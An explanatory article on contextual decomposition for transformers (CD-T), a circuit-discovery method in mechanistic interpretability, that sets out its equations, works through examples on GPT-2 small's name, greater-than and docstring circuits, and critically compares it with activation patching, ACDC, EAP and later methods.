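# Contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T): finding circuits without activation patching

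## Circuits, activation patching and the origins of CD-T

Contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T) is a method for finding which internal parts of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, carry out a given task. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by studying how their parts work. Aliyah Hsu, Bin Yu and coauthors, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in 2024.

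Researchers usually test what part of a model does by replacing its activation (the numbers it produces on a given input) with its activation from another input and seeing how the model's answer changes. This is called activation patching. In the second version of *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (the "ICLR version", after the conference where it appeared), Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue that patching is slow and that the quick approximations to it introduce errors. They offer CD-T as a replacement. Instead of overwriting activations, CD-T splits each one into a share due to one chosen part and a remainder, and carries both forward with fixed equations. They claim that this reduces the search time from hours to seconds.

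### What a circuit is

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. It then keeps a running sum at each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from these sums and adds it back to them. After the last layer, the network converts the sum at the final position into logits, which are raw scores for each possible next token.

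MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) and attention heads do the adding. MLP layers transform the vector at each position separately, while attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query for the position it is writing to, and a key and a value for each position it can read from. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144.

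Since every unit adds to the same sum, a head can in principle influence anything in a later layer. Researchers draw this as a graph, with units as nodes and possible influences as edges. A circuit is a small piece of that graph that accounts for one behavior. The best-known example is the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild*. It accounts for how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to ..." with the recipient's name, a task called indirect object identification. The circuit's 26 heads together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Some heads detect the repetition, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output.

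A task may have several circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models and found that circuits with different connections could be interchangeable.

### Patching one sentence

When researchers apply patching to the Mary and John sentence, they usually measure success by the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 in favor of the right name, and GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

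Suppose a researcher wants to know whether head 9.9 matters (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero). Activation patching takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence, and the researcher stores the activations and the logit difference.
2. In the corrupt run, the model processes a sentence of the same shape with the clue taken out, say "When Alice and Tom went for a walk, Peter gave an apple to". No name repeats, so no answer stands out.
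3. In the patched run, the model processes the original sentence again, but the researcher overwrites the output of head 9.9 with its value from the corrupt run. Everything downstream then recomputes as usual.

If Mary's lead over John shrinks in the third run, the answer depended on something in head 9.9's output. One can also paste the clean value into the corrupt run to test whether that head alone can restore the answer.

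The first two runs happen once, but the third has to be repeated for every pair of head and position. The sentence has 14 tokens, so there are 2,016 pairs to try.

Mean ablation is a variant that replaces a unit's output with its average over many inputs. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Ordinary task sentences all repeat a name, so an average over them would still have contained the information that the circuit uses. They averaged separately for each template to keep the grammar at each position constant. CD-T also needs an average of this kind as its starting point. Overwriting with zeros is simpler, but later layers may depend on a unit's typical output, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer values from a single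 other input, citing the argument that zeros and averages both push a model into states it would never reach by itself.

None of this shows the route by which a head affects the answer. A head in layer 5 might matter only because a head in layer 9 uses its output. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, separates direct from indirect effects by swapping a head's output only along chosen routes, while everything off those routes still receives the clean value. To measure direct effects on the logits, they let the corrupt value travel through the running sum and the MLP layers but not through other heads. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 this way greatly reduced the logit difference, and they called these the Name Mover Heads. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 *raised* it, so these two heads were reducing the model's preference for the right answer. The researchers then looked for earlier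 heads that feed the Name Movers, and so on back towards the input. CD-T searches backwards through the network in much the same way.

All of these interventions show what a network does after it has been altered, which may not be what it was doing before. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. This seems to be a good argument for a method that leaves the computation alone, though Hsu and colleagues argue for CD-T mostly on the basis of speed, approximation error and the level of detail it can reach.

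### Automating the search: ACDC and EAP

Conmy and colleagues automated activation patching with an algorithm called Automated Circuit DisCovery (ACDC). It starts with the full graph and works backward from the output. At each node, it overwrites the activation on each incoming connection, one at a time, with its corrupt value. It then measures how far the model's output probabilities move from the original using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If the overwrite increases the divergence by less than a preset threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection. The remaining connections form the circuit. In one test, the model had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

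The published algorithm tests each connection once, with a separate forward pass (a run of the model from input to output), so it needs tens of thousands of passes even for this small model. The number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, not exponentially as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) write in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Treating each head separately at each token position multiplies the number of passes further.

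ACDC's results also depend on the threshold and the measure of performance, and it tends to miss heads that work against the right answer, such as 10.7 in the example above. Atkinson and Prakash (2024) call its results relatively poor in their teaching notes, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*. Atkinson sees ACDC's value in framing circuit discovery as a task that can be automated, with the results graded against circuits found by hand. Later methods, including CD-T, have adopted this form of grading.

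Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed and colleagues, replaces all those separate tests with one estimate. It relies on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the performance measure L changes as each activation changes slightly. For a connection with clean activation a and corrupt activation a′, the estimate is

effect of patching ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

EAP runs one forward pass to get the clean activations and another to get the corrupt ones. A single backward pass, the same computation used in training, then gives the gradients for every connection. The number of passes stays the same however many connections there are. EAP ranks the connections by the size of the estimate and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

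The formula's weakness is that it extends the slope at the clean activation in a straight line to the corrupt one, although the true curve may bend in between. Syed and colleagues checked this on a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the real patching effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as those effects. The method also fails when the gradient is zero. This rules out KL divergence, ACDC's default measure, because it is at its minimum when the model is unchanged, so its gradient there is zero and every connection gets a score of zero. EAP has to use a different measure, such as the logit difference.

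Poor estimates can still produce a decent ranking, and EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of the three tasks its developers tried. They suggest pruning with EAP first, then running ACDC on what is left.

Within months, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) proposed a fix called EAP-IG. It borrows the idea of integrated gradients, averaging the slope at several points between the corrupt and clean inputs instead of using the slope at only one end. The paper settles on five points, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much computation as EAP, which is still far less than ACDC. Its circuits preserve more of the model's behavior than EAP's do, even though its scores still do not approximate real patching effects accurately, so the improvement must come from something else. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that one variant of EAP-IG has the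 best average performance on MIB, a 2025 benchmark for circuit discovery.

All this narrows what CD-T can claim. "Hours to seconds" is a comparison with ACDC. EAP was already fast, and Hsu and colleagues measure similar runtimes for EAP and CD-T in the ICLR version of their paper. They therefore have to argue that CD-T is more accurate and more detailed than EAP. They say CD-T can score a head at a single token position and EAP cannot. The argument about detail looks weaker than the one about accuracy, because the product in EAP's formula is a sum over positions, and its terms could be kept separate. CD-T is also no longer the only method that works without patching. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe ACC++, a 2026 method that traces the flow of information in a single forward pass.

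### Contextual decomposition before transformers

Before the splitting idea was used on transformers, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) used it on LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and update an internal state as they go. They introduced contextual decomposition (CD) in *Beyond Word Importance* to measure how much a given phrase contributes to a prediction, such as that a review is negative. Yu is also the senior author on CD-T.

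CD writes the state h at every step as a sum, h = β + γ. The relevant part β holds what comes from the phrase alone, and the irrelevant part γ holds everything else, including any interaction between the phrase and the words around it. An LSTM multiplies its internal signals together, so CD expands each product and sorts the resulting terms into one part or the other. Curved functions such as tanh need a further rule, because tanh(β + γ) does not equal tanh(β) + tanh(γ). Murdoch and colleagues average over the two orders in which the parts could arrive:

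share of β = ½ [tanh(β) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(β + γ) − tanh(γ)]

With β = 2 and γ = 1, this gives a new β of about 0.60 and a new γ of about 0.40, which add up to tanh(3) apart from rounding. At every step, β and γ add up to the full activation, so the β that reaches the output can serve as the phrase's score.

The main example was the phrase "used to be my favorite", from a negative review. The other methods tested scored "favorite" as neutral or negative because the surrounding sentiment affected the word's score. CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, as a person would. Its advantage was smaller on single words. In movie reviews, CD's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the coefficients of a simple, transparent model, compared with 0.72 for integrated gradients.

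In 2018, Singh, Murdoch and Yu extended CD to convolutional networks, the standard design for images. In 2019, Jumelet and colleagues adapted it to study how LSTMs handle grammatical number and pronouns. In both cases, the β part came from a piece of the input, either a phrase or a patch of pixels. CD-T lets it come from something inside the network, such as the output of head 9.9, which makes it possible to find circuits rather than only score words.

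### Two versions of the paper

The CD-T paper changed so much between versions that a claim from one may not hold for the other. The version released on July 1, 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers* (Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and three colleagues), looked for a circuit in only one model, a BERT (a transformer that classifies text) trained on prostate pathology reports. It claimed a twofold speed-up over its baseline, path patching, and did not test indirect object identification.

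On October 11, 2024, Hsu and colleagues replaced it with a new version, which they revised lightly the following March and presented at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The new version had a different title and added Georgia Zhou and Yaxuan Huang as authors. It also changed the rule for attention to split the attention weights as well as the values. Three standard tasks replaced the pathology reports: indirect object identification, the later-year task and the Python documentation task. The new version compared CD-T with ACDC and EAP instead of path patching.

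The rewrite also dropped experiments in which CD-T scored words, as the original CD had. In the July 2024 version, Hsu and colleagues used CD-T to find the most telling phrases in movie reviews and news stories, such as "a beautiful madness" in a positive review and "the movie fails" in a negative one. They also asked eleven graduate students to judge its explanations. CD-T did better than LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods for scoring words, at helping the students identify the more accurate of two models and at earning their trust. It did about as well as integrated gradients, except that integrated gradients helped the students more in identifying the more accurate model on news stories.

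## How CD-T splits activations and builds a circuit

CD-T begins at one attention head, the source. It compares the head's output on a sentence, a, with the head's average output over a set of contrasting sentences, the reference mean m, and splits the output in two:

β = a − m

γ = m

CD-T splits the chosen head's output into β, its difference from the average, and γ, the average itself. If one number in the output is 5 on a given sentence and 2 on average, then β is 3 and γ is 2. Everything else in the network at that point, including the output of every other head, counts as γ. CD-T then tracks both parts through the rest of the model, where every activation x equals β + γ.

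This starting split is like mean ablation, since dropping β and keeping γ would leave the head at its average. Hsu and colleagues want β to hold the part of the activation they expect to matter for the task, but they warn that the right split can be subtle and may depend on the task. As with mean ablation, any clue left in the contrasting sentences would end up in the mean, and so in γ.

### Linear layers and curved functions

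Much of a transformer consists of linear layers, which multiply a vector by a matrix W and add a constant vector b, the bias. The multiplication splits cleanly into Wβ and Wγ. The bias belongs to neither part, so the ICLR version borrows a rule from Singh, Murdoch and Yu's work on image networks and divides it in proportion to size:

new β = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

new γ = Wγ + b · |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

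With Wβ = 3, Wγ = 1 and b = 2, the new β is 4.5 and the new γ is 1.5, which add up to the true output of 6. Removing the source would lower the output by only 3, because the bias would remain. So even in a linear layer, β can differ from the effect of removing the source.

For the curved functions inside MLP layers, CD-T inherits the averaging rule that the original CD used for tanh. The July 2024 version of the paper spells it out for ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero:

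new β = ½ [ReLU(β) + ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(γ)]

The formula for γ is the same with β and γ swapped. A neuron that outputs zero can still pass on nonzero values of β and γ, as long as they sum to zero. For example, if β = 2 and γ = −3, the total input is −1 and the neuron outputs zero, but the rule passes on a β of 1 and a γ of −1.

### Two rules for attention

Attention is harder to split because it multiplies queries, keys and values together, and the source may have contributed to any of them.

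In the July 2024 version, Hsu and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty. They kept the attention weights the model had computed and split only the values, so a head's β output is the weighted sum of the β parts of the values. They wrote that the weights could also be split, but that splitting only the values was easier to implement and gave reliable results.

The ICLR version splits the weights too. It first applies the linear rule to get β and γ parts for the query q, the key k and the value v. It then proceeds as follows, where d is the length of the key vector and a letter without a subscript stands for the full quantity:

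| Step | Relevant part | Irrelevant part |
|---|---|---|
| Score s | sᵦ = kᵦ · qᵦ / √d | k · q / √d − sᵦ |
| Weights w | wᵦ = softmax(sᵦ) | softmax(s) − wᵦ |
| Output z | zᵦ = wᵦ · vᵦ | w · v − zᵦ |

In models like GPT-2, a mask first blocks attention to later positions. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the weights add up to 1. Finally, the linear rule converts z into what the head adds to the residual stream.

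The table follows the principle that β should receive only the terms that depend on β alone. All other terms go to γ, including those that mix the source with the rest of the network.

Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues published the softmax formula in *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (2021), three years before Hsu and colleagues presented their rules for transformers as new. They used it for a recurrent network with a single attention head. The ICLR version of the CD-T paper does not cite their work. Kersten and colleagues also gave a rule for layer normalization, which is also nonlinear because it rescales each vector by its own spread. Hsu and colleagues call attention the only module that still lacked a rule, although GPT-2 uses layer normalization throughout.

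Kersten and colleagues tested whether the subject of a sentence contributes more to the verb form that agrees with it than to the one that does not. They compared models with and without attention, in English and Dutch. For plural subjects, some scores were higher for the verb form that does not agree. The decomposition or the models could be at fault, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

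### A worked example

A small attention head can illustrate how the two rules behave. It reads from two positions and has one-dimensional keys and no biases. The query is 2 and the keys are 1 and 0, so the scores are 2 and 0 and the weights are 0.881 and 0.119. The values are 4 and 0, so the head's output is 0.881 × 4, or 3.52.

In case A, the source supplies the whole query and nothing else. Without the source, the query and both scores are zero, so the head splits its attention evenly and the output falls by 1.52 to 2. Both CD-T rules still give β = 0, because they multiply the weights by the β part of the values, and the source contributes nothing to the values here.

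In case B, the source contributes 3 of the 4 in the first value and nothing to the query or the keys. Removing it lowers the output by 0.881 × 3, or 2.64, and the July 2024 rule gives the same result. Under the ICLR rule, the source's share of the scores is zero, so softmax receives two zeros and returns weights of 0.5 each. The rule therefore gives 0.5 × 3, or 1.5.

| | Change if the source is gone | β, July 2024 rule | β, ICLR rule |
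|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: source supplies the query | 1.52 | 0 | 0 |
| Case B: source supplies 3 of the first value | 2.64 | 2.64 | 1.5 |

Because of the equal weights, the ICLR rule also doesn't distinguish a source that writes where the head attends from one that writes elsewhere, unless the source also contributes to both the query and the keys. If we move the source's 3 to the second position, which gets little attention weight, and let the rest of the network supply −3 there so that the value is still 0, removing the source changes the output by only 0.36. The July 2024 rule again gives the correct value, while the ICLR rule still gives 1.5. The discrepancy is worse in longer texts. At the end of a 14-token sentence, softmax over zeros gives each position a weight of 1/14, and the β of case B would shrink to 0.21.

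All these figures follow from the published equations. The code released by Hsu and colleagues may handle some steps differently. Cases as pure as A and B should be rare in a real model, because a head computes its query, keys and values from the same residual stream, so an earlier source usually feeds all three.

Case A still resembles what the steering heads do to the Name Mover Heads in the Mary and John circuit. The steering heads write to the last position, where the Name Movers compute their query. Under the ICLR equations, if the source is one of these heads at the last position only, a Name Mover's β can come only from the value it reads at that position, and its shift of attention from "John" to "Mary" goes into γ. Hsu and colleagues report that several steering heads score highly anyway. If the code follows the equations, those scores reflect something other than the steering.

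### Exact sums, chosen credit

Hsu and colleagues say that, unlike EAP, CD-T uses equations "with no approximations". This is true in the sense that β and γ add up to the model's true activation, apart from rounding. The attention rules define γ as whatever remains after β, and the other rules also preserve the total.

But the parts can add up to the exact total even when each is the wrong size. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, made this point about the original CD. In their tests on a language model, the two parts summed to the true output with a relative error below 0.00001. They noted that this figure doesn't measure errors in how CD divides credit between the chosen words and their interactions with the other words. Changing the other words can change β, even though β should reflect only the chosen words.

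EAP estimates the effect of patching, which is defined independently of EAP, so one can measure the estimate's error. CD-T's β has no approximation error because CD-T's own equations define it. But a circuit search has to use β as a measure of how much a head matters, and for that purpose the gap between 2.64 and 1.5 is an error.

The July 2024 version describes the score as the direct effect of a source on its target, the same thing that path patching measures. The ICLR version says that CD-T covers direct and indirect effects together and does not distinguish them. The ICLR description is closer, since β passes through all the heads and MLP layers in between, but it is still incomplete. The β that reaches the target includes some of the indirect effect a source has by changing an intermediate head's values, but none of the effect it has by changing that head's attention pattern.

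A later method, *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), keeps the simpler attention rule. It splits each activation into any number of parts and carries them all forward while holding the attention weights and the MLP activations fixed. On the small head above, DePass would give the same answers as the July 2024 rule, 0 in case A and 2.64 in case B. Hong and colleagues tested it on much larger models than GPT-2 small. In Llama-2-7b-chat, disabling the components that DePass ranked highest reduced accuracy more than disabling those chosen by a gradient-based score. They did not include CD-T in that comparison.

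DePass also has arbitrary steps. It divides each MLP neuron's output among the parts using a softmax over their contributions to the neuron's input. If there are two parts, and the first contributed 2 and the second 0, the second still gets 12% of the credit. The shares also add up exactly to the neuron's output.

The July 2024 rule is better than the ICLR version's rule on these examples. But the two versions of the paper use different models, tasks and baselines, so their experiments do not show which rule finds better circuits.

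### Searching for the circuit

The equations give the contribution of one head to one later point in the network. To build a circuit, the ICLR version applies them repeatedly, working back from the output:

1. Take the model's output as the first target.
2. For each head that comes before the target, split its activation at the reference mean, carry both parts forward to the target, and compute a relevance score.
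3. Divide each score by the average for that head's layer. Add the heads with the highest scores to the circuit.
4. Prune the new heads by dropping any whose removal improves performance on the task.
5. Stop if the circuit performs well enough, if it does no better than in the previous round, or if no earlier heads remain. Otherwise, make the new heads the targets and go back to step 2.

The circuit contains only attention heads, or heads at particular token positions. The MLP layers always stay in place.

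When the target is the output, the relevance score is usually the task's own measure applied to β. For the Mary and John sentence, this is the β part of the logit for "Mary" minus the β part of the logit for "John". A head inside the network has no right or wrong answer, so CD-T uses a substitute based on size:

relevance = (sum of |β| over the target's activation) / (sum of |γ| over the same activation)

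If β is (3, −1) and γ is (2, 6), the score is 4/8, or 0.5. With several targets, CD-T adds up their scores. After the first round, the score measures how strongly a source affects the target in any way. Only the reference mean ties the score to the task, by removing from β whatever the head also does on the contrasting sentences.

The July 2024 version used a cruder procedure. It averaged the absolute values of β without dividing by γ, kept the top six heads in each round, and continued until it reached the input, without pruning. Hsu and colleagues ran it on 20 pathology reports and kept the heads that appeared most often at each level. The 20 circuits usually differed by only one or two heads in some levels.

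Both scores for internal targets ignore sign. A β of (−3, 1) also scores 0.5, although it pushes the target in the opposite direction. Hsu and colleagues list this as a limitation but also consider it useful, because it lets CD-T find heads such as 10.7 that work against the right answer. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts CD-T to other languages, treats it as a fault because the score can favor heads that are irrelevant to the task or support the wrong label.

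The pruning step works against the benefit that Hsu and colleagues have in mind. Removing head 10.7 tends to raise the logit difference, so a rule that drops any head whose removal improves performance would tend to discard it. They also describe a gentler form of pruning that drops the heads with the least impact, and say that pruning was sometimes unnecessary. Keeping the opposing heads in the final circuit would require either the gentler pruning or no pruning.

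Several other steps rest on rules of thumb. Hsu and colleagues divide scores by the layer average because scores from different layers are on different scales. They also choose how many heads to keep. In the comparison with circuits found by hand, they varied the cutoff between the top 10% and the top 1% of nodes. They found that no single cutoff rule works in every case because the spread of scores varies too much.

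CD-T also adjusts the decomposition when β and γ have opposite signs at the same position in a vector, setting one to zero and giving the other their sum. This guards against instability that can build up over many layers as two large numbers nearly cancel. A β of 5 and a γ of −3 would become 2 and 0, or 0 and 2; the paper does not specify which one becomes zero. The sum is still exact, but the credit has changed again, since β is now 2 or 0 even though removing the source would have changed the activation by 5.

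### Cost

Carrying one split through the network takes about as much computation as an ordinary forward pass, and often less, because the program can store the activations before the source and skip everything after the target. It uses less than three times the memory of an ordinary pass. The total computation grows linearly with the number of nodes and the number of example sentences.

For GPT-2 small, the first round takes 144 passes per sentence, one for each head. Treating each head separately at each of 14 positions raises this to 2,016, the same number of runs that plain activation patching would need. Hsu and colleagues use 25 sentences for this task, so the first round would then take about 50,000 passes, though a graphics processor can run many of them at once.

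So CD-T needs as many runs as patching each node once. It takes less work than the published ACDC algorithm because it scores nodes, while ACDC tests the connections between them, which are far more numerous. The twofold speed-up in the July 2024 version comes from using one run per source, where path patching needs two. DePass can reduce the number of runs further by carrying a separate part for every head in a layer through the same pass.

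### What "patch-free" covers

CD-T computes relevance scores without patching, so no head receives a value from another input. The model processes the original sentence with its activations unchanged, and the equations only track where those activations came from.

The reference mean comes from other inputs, so someone has to choose or construct contrasting sentences and run the model on them first, as for mean ablation. This weakens Hsu and colleagues' claim that CD-T needs no manually crafted examples.

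The rest of the search still relies on interventions. The algorithm decides whether to prune a head by removing it and measuring the change in performance, and decides whether to stop by ablating every head outside the circuit and running what is left. Hsu and colleagues call CD-T "a node-level patching technique" when explaining the setup of their comparison with ACDC and EAP.

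## How well CD-T recovers circuits found by hand

In the ICLR version, Hsu and colleagues used three tasks to check whether CD-T finds the same attention heads as researchers who had worked out the circuits by hand.

### The three tasks

The first task is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where the model must complete the Mary and John sentence with "Mary". The metric is the logit difference between the two names. Hsu and colleagues used 25 sentences from mixed templates to search for the circuit. They calculated the reference mean from sentences with random names in the three name slots.

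The greater-than task also uses GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1517 to the year 15", the model should continue with a number above 17. The metric is the total probability of the later years minus that of the earlier ones. The search used 100 sentences, and the reference mean came from 100 more in which the end year falls in an earlier century than the start year.

Docstring completion uses a much smaller model, with four layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. The prompt is a Python function with arguments such as "load", "size", "files" and "last", followed by documentation that describes them in order. After the documentation has described "load" and "size", the model should write "files". The metric is the logit of the correct argument minus the highest logit among the function's other arguments. The search used 100 examples. For the reference mean, Hsu and colleagues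 randomized the variable names in both the function and its documentation. The model gets only 60 to 65% of the task's prompts right, so they kept only those it answers correctly.

The hand-found circuits contain 26 of the 144 heads for the name task, 8 of 144 for greater-than and 8 of 32 for docstring.

### Scores and running times

Hsu and colleagues measure the match with ROC AUC. Each cutoff on the relevance scores gives a different circuit. For each circuit, they plot the share of reference heads it includes against the share of other heads it wrongly includes, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. For a complete ranking of the heads, this area equals the probability that a randomly chosen reference head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

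CD-T averaged 0.97 over the three tasks. The maximum score is 1, so it must have scored about 0.9 or more on each. EAP was about as fast as CD-T and did slightly worse on the name task and greater-than, but not on docstring. ACDC scored no better than CD-T and often took hours where CD-T took seconds.

An outside test supports the claim about speed. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that runs many discovery methods through one interface. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the library's implementation of CD-T took 25 seconds to find and evaluate a circuit, compared with 66 seconds for EAP and 3,322 seconds (about 55 minutes) for ACDC.

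The score of 0.97 is harder to interpret. CD-T's cutoffs, from the top 10% to the top 1% of nodes, keep between one and about fourteen of GPT-2 small's heads in each round, so they cover only part of the curve. The paper doesn't explain how Hsu and colleagues filled in the rest. The circuits are also built over several rounds with changing targets rather than from a single ranking, so the usual reading of the score as a probability is only approximate.

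The 0.97 figure also cannot be compared with ACDC's published results. Hsu and colleagues ran ACDC and EAP at the level of nodes, while the 0.596 average that Atkinson and Prakash cite for ACDC comes from tests that scored connections and included other tasks.

### The name task, head by head

Hsu and colleagues also go through the name task step by step and identify the heads that stand out. The table compares these heads with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

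| Role | Wang and colleagues | CD-T |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover: copies the remaining name to the output | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | all three |
| Negative Name Mover: works against the right answer | 10.7, 11.10 | both |
| Backup Name Mover: takes over if the Name Movers fail | eight heads: two in layer 9, four in layer 10 and two in layer 11 | 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 |
| S-Inhibition: steers the Name Movers away from the repeated name | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.10 |
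| Induction: detects the repetition with help from the Previous Token Heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, and also 5.10 |
| Duplicate Token: detects the repetition directly | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Previous Token: passes each token's identity to the next position | 2.2, 4.11 | both |

In total, CD-T finds 17 of the 26 heads in the hand-found circuit, plus head 5.10, which is not in it. Hsu and colleagues call the agreement "significant but not perfect". It is best for the heads nearest the output. Further back, head 3.0 scores so highly that it mostly obscures the other two Duplicate Token Heads, and several heads outside the hand-found circuit score about as high as those in it.

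Hsu and colleagues attribute CD-T's good scores partly to its success with negative and backup heads, which they say other methods struggle to find. CD-T picks out both negative heads in the first round, but only three of the eight backup heads stand out. This may be because CD-T never disables the Name Movers, so it measures only what the backup heads do while the Name Movers are working.

Only the first round of this walk-through follows the automatic algorithm. That round found the Name Movers, the negative heads and the three backup heads. For the later rounds, Hsu and colleagues used Wang and colleagues' analysis to decide which heads to trace back from and which positions to search. For example, they looked for S-Inhibition Heads only at the last token and for Induction Heads only at the second "John". The automatic algorithm would have had to find these positions itself and would have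 used every newly selected head as a target. The later rounds therefore show that CD-T can confirm much of a known circuit when researchers already know where to look.

CD-T's attention rule doesn't count steering through the query alone, so the high scores of the S-Inhibition Heads show only that what they write at the last position reaches the Name Movers' output in some form. Hsu and colleagues also used the queries, keys and values as targets, and the results looked much the same. If the score barely changes with the target, we can't use it to determine whether a head steers attention or supplies content.

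### Heads at particular positions

Hsu and colleagues say CD-T is the first method to find heads at specific positions efficiently. The walk-through is their main evidence that CD-T finds the right heads at the right positions. The ROC AUC comparison doesn't test this, because the comparison treats each head as a single node across all positions.

EAP can now separate positions too. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) introduced a version called PEAP that scores each connection at each position. For connections that cross positions, it recomputes a head's output with one query, key or value replaced, then multiplies the change in output by the gradient. PEAP can therefore attribute effects to changes in a query, which CD-T's attention rule can't. They presented it a few months after the CD-T paper appeared at ICLR, so Hsu and colleagues may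 still have been first.

Haklay and colleagues also show why positions matter. A connection that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another looks useless when the two scores are added. On the name task in GPT-2 small, allowing such cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, while changing only the sample of sentences changed 3.9%.

Haklay and colleagues also address a practical problem for any method that distinguishes token positions. In sentences of different lengths, the fifth token may be a name in one and a verb in another. PEAP therefore groups tokens into labeled spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject, and a language model can write and apply the labels. Hsu and colleagues used the position labels that Wang and colleagues had already worked out for the name task. Haklay and colleagues tested PEAP on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million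 parameters, and on Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion. GPT-2 small is the largest model tested in the ICLR version of the CD-T paper.

### Problems with the comparison

Hsu and colleagues left out EAP-IG, saying that it performs about as well as EAP on these tasks and takes longer. This seems reasonable for recovering known heads. When Seth and colleagues compared each method's top 15 nodes with a list of 15 heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit, EAP and EAP-IG each found 60% of the heads. A third variant, EAP-GP, found 67%. The omission matters more when measuring how well a circuit preserves the model's behavior, because EAP-IG has a clearer advantage there.

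Restricting the comparison to attention heads is a bigger limitation. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien, who worked out the greater-than circuit by hand in 2023, also studied the MLP layers and removed most of them from their circuit. Hsu and colleagues kept every MLP layer and compared only the heads, which they acknowledge makes their reference circuit different from the published one. The score therefore doesn't test whether CD-T can identify which MLP layers matter.

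The reference list for the name task includes head 11.0 instead of 11.10, which the walk-through correctly names as a Negative Name Mover. This may be only a typing error. If the same list was used for scoring, 11.10 was counted as wrong and 11.0, which isn't in the circuit, was counted as right. With 26 reference heads, swapping one could change the score by up to about 0.05. That is enough to matter when CD-T and EAP differ only slightly, although the error would probably have counted against CD-T.

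The most serious challenge comes from Seth and colleagues' test of CD-T, which found none of the 15 heads on their list. Twelve of its top 15 nodes were MLP layers, and the other three were heads outside the list. Unlike the original test, this one used Seth and colleagues' own implementation and ranked heads and MLP layers together. With MLP layers in 12 of the 15 places, CD-T could have matched at most three heads. They also ran it only on ordinary task sentences, whereas the original takes its reference mean from sentences with changed names. Without that contrast, β may include much of what a component does on any sentence, which could rank MLP layers higher because they do a lot of general processing.

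Seth and colleagues changed too much at once and used only one random seed, so their result is not a failed replication. But it suggests that CD-T's good results may depend heavily on choosing the right contrasting sentences and considering only attention heads. Running the original code with and without each of these choices would show which one matters.

### How good is the answer key?

Hsu and colleagues call hand-found circuits an "imperfect reference standard", and their docstring results are an example. They list nine different heads in CD-T's circuit. Five are among the eight in the reference circuit, which Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak found by hand in 2023. Another three are heads that Heimersheim and Janiak added later because they helped with the task. Only head 0.0 appears in neither version. Because Hsu and colleagues used the original eight heads as the reference, all four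 of the others would count as mistakes.

A task may have more than one correct circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that could do the name task with all other connections set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. Both circuits chose the right name every time, but only 4.1% of their combined connections appeared in both, about as many as expected by chance. For docstring completion, the overlap was 11.0%.

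A list of heads can still be useful as a reference. Each of the two name circuits has more than 1,100 connections among 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, so they could share most of their heads while connecting them differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found more agreement than a count of connections suggests. In all but the smallest of their five models, the connections shared by most of their copying circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

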